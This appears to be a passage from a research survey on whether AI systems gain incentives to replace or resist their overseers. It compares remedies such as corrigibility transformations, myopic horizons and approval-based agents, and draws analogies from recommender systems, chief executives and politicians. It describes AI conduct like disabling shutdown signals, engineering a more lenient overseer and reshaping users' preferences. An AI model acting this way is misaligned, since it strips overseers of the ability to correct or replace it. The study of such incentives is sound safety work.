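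Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent on the way to its goal had to cross a tile that might send a shutdown signal. Some of these tiles were proper and others improper, and the agent could disable either kind but was supposed to disable only the improper ones. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did, even with extra reward for accepting updates. In the second, an agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision led to an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour. A large reward for being updated also worked fairly well, but agents given this reward often ignored a ripe fruit beside them and went looking for an update.

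The agents learned these goals from approximate values. The same estimate applies whether the AI accepts or rejects, so an error in it can't remove the bonus for accepting. The error can still make the AI choose the wrong ordinary action, such as losing the paperwork. Hudson calls the results preliminary and says tests with language models still need to be done.

### Shortening the horizon

The transformation keeps the benefits of planning ahead by including the future in each immediate reward. A simpler remedy is for the AI to care less about the future. Suppose replacing Ada costs the AI $c$ now and gains it $g$ in every later period. Replacement pays if

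$$\gamma(g + \gamma g + \gamma^2 g + \dots) = \frac{\gamma g}{1-\gamma} > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \gamma > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $g = 0.35$, the threshold is 0.59. An AI with $\gamma = 0.55$ would leave Ada alone. It would also accept Ada as Ben's successor if it lost 0.5 by blocking her, because it would gain the same 0.35 per period by keeping Ben.

The same discount factor makes the AI bad at purchasing. At $\gamma = 0.55$, an investment is worthwhile only if it returns more than 82% of its cost in every later period, so the AI would refuse to spend $1,000 on a refrigerator that saved the hospital $800 every month. Causal path-specific objectives are meant to avoid this trade-off by excluding from the score any reward that reaches the AI through a chosen variable, such as who holds the seat.

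Designers also have to know $c$ and $g$. If the AI finds a way to replace Ada that lowers $c$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.22. If $c$ stays at 0.5 but the scheme works only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.74, so an AI that gets better at such schemes may acquire the incentive without any change to its objective. An AI that cares little about the future also cares little about what its successors will do, so it would build whichever system was easiest to build today, including one with a longer horizon.

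Hudson describes myopic goals as often corrigible but less effective, and says that supervising an AI's steps instead of its final results can recover only part of the lost effectiveness. With this kind of supervision, the AI looks one step ahead, and the person judging the step considers its longer-term consequences.

### Acting as the present overseer would wish

Christiano's approval-based agents take this further by making the overseer's judgement the whole objective. At each step the AI predicts how highly its present overseer would rate each available action, and takes the one with the highest predicted rating:

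$$a_t = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\text{rating}_{h_t}(a)\big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the person overseeing the AI when it chooses. The AI isn't trying to get high ratings in the future, so it gains nothing from having an overseer who rates more generously. If Ada would rate ordering ethical gloves at 0.9 and helping Ben to replace her at 0.1, the AI orders the gloves.

In a discussion on Arbital, a supporter of this approach gives the example of a user who tells an AI to paint all the cars pink. The AI takes the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would want the cars painted efficiently but would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the AI should learn to avoid such plans. The supporter hopes this will turn most safety problems into ordinary learning problems, but acknowledges that the other participant doesn't expect the learning to be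 easy.

The rating has to come from the person in charge when the AI chooses, before the action takes effect. If the AI instead maximised the rating it actually received after acting, and the overseer changed before that rating was given, it would gain by installing the more easily satisfied Ben, as under occupant-at-the-time scoring. Hudson's transformation uses the same timing to stop an AI from gaining by altering its own beliefs or goal.

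With the correct timing, the AI has no reason of its own to resist a handover, but Ada might. If she would rate losing Ben's paperwork at 0.8 and filing it at 0.4, the AI loses the paperwork. Once Ben takes over, the AI follows his judgement and doesn't try to reinstate her. The remaining danger lies in a dismissed overseer's last few days of authority, and a hospital could reduce it by having the board rate any action that affects appointments.

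The AI is also limited by what Ada can foresee. She might approve a routine report without realising that one paragraph will lead to her losing the job. The AI has no motive to include that paragraph, but it has a motive to omit it only if it predicts how she would rate the report if she understood the consequences. The more it relies on such idealised ratings, the less it depends on what Ada has actually said.

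Prediction errors matter more when the AI has many options. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good actions, and its predicted ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the action it picks will look about 0.32 better than it is. Such an AI could overrate an action that gets Ada fired.

### How the remedies compare

The table judges each design within its own model, on the basis of the results and calculations above. No design passes all four tests.

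| Remedy | No incentive to replace | No incentive to resist a legitimate handover | Robust to a wrong model | Safeguard survives in successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal fixed in the past (PreDCA) | Mostly. The AI may still favour someone who serves Ada's wishes better | No, unless the original user valued succession | No. A mistaken choice of user could be permanent | Probably, for systems the AI builds. A fresh installation might pick a new user |
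| Default policy | Only if the default wouldn't itself have changed the occupant | Only if the default leads to the same handover | No. Models that fit the data equally well can disagree | Probably, if successors keep the same starting point and default |
| Compensation | For a simple swap, but not for one tied to bad news | For a simple handover | Partly. Errors in the AI's own estimates cancel, but fixed payments can be wrong | No, in Soares and colleagues' version |
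| Corrigibility transformation | Only if a new principal arrives as an update to the goal | Only if the handover does nothing but change the goal | Partly. The AI still accepts updates but may choose bad actions | Yes, if designers can list the actions that create unsafe successors |
| Short horizon | Only below the threshold | Only below the threshold | No. A cheaper method lowers the threshold | No |
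| Approval of the present overseer | Yes, unless the overseer would approve | Only if the outgoing overseer doesn't want to resist | No. Errors matter more as options multiply | Only if the overseer insists on it |

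## Is there evidence of this incentive outside the formal models?

No experiment discussed here lets a trained agent replace the human it serves, so none directly measures an incentive to do so. The people stayed the same in the bystander experiments and the gridworld with the locked door. In some safety tests, language models have acted against people who were deciding whether to replace the models, but these tests don't isolate the objectives studied here.

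The closest evidence comes from learning systems that can change their mix of users, and from chief executives and politicians who can influence who judges them.

### A recommender that changes its users

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender might drive away unpredictable people, which resembles replacing Ada, or change what a person likes, which resembles changing Ada's mind.

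They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The incentives calculated for Ada and Ben are present in this sense. Whether an AI would learn to act on them also depends on how its developers train it.

In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

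| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 at the next step. The agent's discount factor was 0, so it was supposed to ignore the future and defect. If it cooperated, it gave up immediate reward to improve its later situation, as the purchasing AI does when it loses 0.05 to install Ben.

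Agents that learned by ordinary methods almost always defected. *Population-based training* trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this method, agents from large populations often cooperated, especially when replacements were frequent. A second test, in which a system could make one number easier to predict by deliberately mispredicting another, gave similar results.

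Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. Selection can favour copies that do well over several steps, even if each copy learns only from the present. Cooperation can also appear to increase reward because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time. This second effect doesn't require a population. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, led to mostly cooperative behaviour in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers chose starting conditions to encourage it.

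These results weaken the case for shortening an AI's planning horizon as a remedy. Suppose a supplier tests 100 purchasing AI systems in different hospitals and copies the ones with the highest satisfaction scores. A system that happened to get a demanding overseer replaced would score well, so the supplier would copy it, even if the system never planned beyond the current order.

The proposed fix, *context swapping*, rotates the agents through different copies of the environment, so that the next agent benefits from what the last one did. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent replacements still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Hiding an incentive this way has an advantage over first-occupant scoring, because removing a system's reason to change people's wishes doesn't necessarily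 give it a reason to preserve them, so it could leave a legitimate handover alone.

The fix failed in the experiment that most resembles a change of principal. A small neural network recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. When a user liked the top article more, users of that type came back more often. Seeing an article also increased users' interest in its topic. Population-based training selected the most accurate recommenders in 20 trials, and another 20 matching trials ran without selection.

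With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the mix of users and their interests changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the users were typically all of one type. Recommenders with selection also changed their users more than equally accurate recommenders without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was lower.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the user populations become more different over time, so a recommender that has adapted to one group may do badly with the next. Hospitals also differ from one another, so rotating purchasing systems between them might fail for the same reason.

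Because the simulation was designed so that recommendations would change the users, it can't show how often this happens in reality. The evidence is the extra change that selection caused. The pattern depended on starting with a fairly even mix of users and that mix changing faster than people's interests. No user could instruct the recommender or shut it down, so the experiment supports a preference for people who are easier to predict but doesn't test a preference for lenient overseers.

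### When dissatisfied users leave

A system's score can also improve because dissatisfied people leave, even if nobody selects for this effect. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service whose developers repeatedly retrain it on data from its current users. The expected number of users from group $k$ in the next round is

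$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu\big(\mathcal{R}_k(m_t)\big) + b_k.$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the current expected number of users in the group, $m_t$ is the current version of the service, $\mathcal{R}_k$ is its average error for the group, and $b_k$ is the number of new users. The function $\nu$ gives the fraction of existing users who stay, which falls as the error rises.

Suppose a purchasing service has 1,000 users with wishes like Ada's and 1,000 with wishes like Ben's. It gets 40% of orders wrong for the first group and 5% for the second. The fraction who stay is 1 minus the error rate, and 50 new users join each group every round. If the service itself never changes:

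| Round | Users like Ada | Users like Ben | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 650 | 1,000 | 18.8% |
| 2 | 440 | 1,000 | 15.7% |
| Long run | 125 | 1,000 | 8.9% |

The average error falls by more than half, although the service hasn't improved for anyone. Retraining can make the service worse for people like Ada, because they now contribute less to the average that the developers are trying to minimise.

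A service can lose more of one group even if neither is harder to serve at the start. In another of the paper's examples, a service picks one number for two equally large groups, one that wants −1 and one that wants +1. Picking 0 treats them equally. But if the error is the squared distance from what a group wants, and a fraction $e^{-\text{error}}$ of each group stays, a small imbalance between the groups grows by about 10% in the next round. Retraining then moves the number towards the larger group, which drives away more of the smaller one.

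Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with similarly high accuracy for two groups of equal size. In most runs, accuracy for whichever group had become the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, gives more weight to the cases with the highest loss, without requiring data on group membership. In the simulation, it kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

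They then tested the idea on software that suggests the next word of a tweet. They collected 1,000 responses from people who copied out tweets in either African-American or Standard American English, rated the software and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user population would change. The remedy raised the median satisfaction rating for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the estimated fraction of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Nobody in the study actually abandoned a service, and the participants were assigned a dialect.

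Each version of the software was fitted only to the data available at the time, so it wasn't trying to get rid of anyone. The remedy also depends on training that doesn't look ahead. An AI that planned ahead and judged itself by its worst-served remaining user would gain if that user left, as happens under the minimum rule when the AI can change the roster.

### Planning to influence real people

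These studies from 2018 and 2020 used very small models, and their learning systems didn't explicitly plan how to affect people. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) built robots that do plan this. Their paper, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, defines influence as changing a person's behaviour in a way that increases the robot's reward. Each robot treats the person's strategy as something it can't observe directly but can change through its actions, and it keeps updating its estimate of how the person is adapting.

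In the studies, 11 people interacted with a drone and 20 drove a simulated car beside an autonomous one. Earlier methods influenced the participants at first, but they gradually learned to avoid or ignore the robots. The new method kept its influence better over more than 25 interactions.

The designers built these robots to seek influence, so the studies can't show whether an AI would develop this incentive on its own. The robots also couldn't exchange their participants for other people. But the results suggest that Ada might also learn to resist an AI's attempts to change her mind. Replacing her with Ben could then become more attractive to the AI, because he wouldn't yet have learned to resist.

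### Chief executives who help choose their board

Unlike the robots in these studies, some people can influence who oversees them. A company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive, but the chief executive often has a say in who joins the board.

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, model this as a negotiation between the chief executive and the existing directors over who will fill vacancies. The chief executive wants less monitoring. Success makes them seem more able relative to possible successors, which gives them more bargaining power to obtain a less independent board. The directors may agree because monitoring becomes less valuable as they grow more confident in the chief executive.

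The hospital board could reason the same way. If it is also 95% confident in the purchasing AI's orders, it may willingly appoint the lenient Ben, and the AI wouldn't have to deceive anyone. But if that confidence is misplaced, the board will have removed the person most likely to discover the mistake.

Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, tested the model's predictions on American companies, using 87,734 annual observations from 1918 to 2011. Board independence rose when a new chief executive arrived and then declined with each year they stayed. The decline was faster after good results and slower when activist investors targeted the company. After poor results, companies were less likely to replace powerful chief executives than less powerful ones.

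A more direct study of appointments, *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that companies chose fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee.

After new American rules strengthened board independence in 2002 and 2003, boards no longer became less independent the longer a chief executive served. But long-serving chief executives became more likely to chair the board themselves. Graham and colleagues interpret this as chief executives substituting one form of influence for another. An AI that could no longer affect who oversees it might similarly try to affect what its overseer is allowed to do.

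A less independent board isn't necessarily harmful, since an able chief executive may need less monitoring. To look for signs of harm, Graham and colleagues examined share prices when chief executives died or left because of serious illness. Over the five days around the announcement, returns were about 3% higher when a powerful chief executive left than when a less powerful one did. This suggests that investors thought some powerful chief executives had stayed too long. It doesn't show that these executives had deliberately weakened their boards, because the researchers also counted founding the company and long tenure as signs of power.

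### Politicians who drive out their opponents

A politician may be able to influence who votes instead of persuading the existing voters. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) models an incumbent who wants the largest possible share of the vote. Voters belong to one of two groups and tend to support a leader from their own. The incumbent can tax each member of the other group and give the money to his own, but some of the money is wasted. The tax makes that group like him less, but it also makes some of its members move away.

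Suppose there are two groups of 100 voters, and a politician has the support of 80% of his own group and 30% of the other, or 55% overall. A tax lowers his support in the other group to 20% and, for simplicity, leaves his own group's support unchanged. If 10 members of the other group leave and his support among the rest stays at 20%, his overall share falls to 51.6%. If 40 leave, it rises to 57.5%. His share ends up higher than the original 55% if at least 29 leave.

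When individual opinions are evenly spread over a range, the model's condition for a small tax to increase his share is

$$\frac{-r'(0)\,v_0}{r(0)\,(1+r(0))} > \frac{(1-\sigma)\,v_1'(0)}{2(1-\pi)}.$$

The left side measures the gain from changing the electorate. It depends on the number of opponents per supporter before the tax, $r(0)$, on how quickly the tax reduces that number, $-r'(0)$, and on the strength of group loyalty, $v_0$. The right side measures the votes lost through waste. It depends on the fraction of the money that reaches his supporters, $\sigma$, on how strongly voters respond to the policy, $v_1'(0)$, and on the probability that his challenger comes from his own group, $\pi$.

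Glaeser and Shleifer predict that a politician with a longer horizon gains more from driving people out of a city, because people take time to move, and that the strategy works better when they can move easily. It can leave both those who leave and those who stay poorer. Economists often expect instead that politicians who plan ahead will avoid ruining their cities, and that the threat of people leaving will discourage bad policies.

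"The Curley Effect", by Glaeser and Shleifer, is named after James Michael Curley, who won four terms as mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century. He gave poor Irish residents jobs and public works, and insulted the city's richer Anglo-Saxon residents, many of whom moved to the suburbs. Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, compared with 63.9% for the country. But Curley also lost at least five elections for mayor, including those of 1949 and 1951, when most of the old elite had already left. This is consistent with the model, in which driving out the other group helps a politician less against a challenger from his own group.

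In Detroit, Coleman Young won the 1973 mayoral election by 4 percentage points, and later beat his last white opponent by 32. Between 1970 and 1990, the black share of the population rose from 43.7% to 75.7% while the total population fell by almost a third. Glaeser and Shleifer say they can't be sure that Young meant to drive white residents out, since suburbanisation, the decline of the car industry and racist hostility towards him also mattered. In their third case, Zimbabwe's president Robert Mugabe openly encouraged white opponents to leave, so his intention is clearer than Young's.

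Glaeser and Shleifer also ask why mayors of New York and Chicago didn't do the same. New York covered 303 square miles, compared with Boston's 48, so it was harder to move out and keep a job in the city. Harold Washington, Chicago's first black mayor, was already 60 when he took office and had less time to benefit. They call both explanations conjectural, though both fit the model. The three cases were chosen to illustrate the effect, so they can't show how common it is.

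### How far the comparison with an AI goes

Curley's incentive resembles occupant-at-the-time scoring, because people who have left no longer affect the result. In both cases, planning further ahead strengthens the incentive. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that term limits could help by shortening a politician's horizon, and that giving some decisions to a wider electorate could also help. Having the hospital board rate any action that affects appointments would work like a wider electorate.

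The chief executive is closer to an AI that prefers a lenient overseer, although their bargaining power may differ. A chief executive is powerful partly because a good successor is hard to find. The AI would have little bargaining power if the hospital could install another purchasing system overnight, and more if the staff no longer knew how to order supplies without it.

The comparison is weakest on motives. Politicians want to stay in office and chief executives want less monitoring, but an AI in an assistance game has no reward apart from the human's. It may prefer Ben because it mistakenly believes that he will get Ada more of what she wants, and the human cases provide no evidence about that kind of mistake. They are more relevant to an AI whose objective rewards it for high ratings or for staying switched on, whatever its designers intended.

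They also don't support the idea that an AI would seek a more capable principal, as it might if it maximised the empowerment of whoever held that role. In Hermalin and Weisbach's work, the chief executive would prefer a board that controls less.
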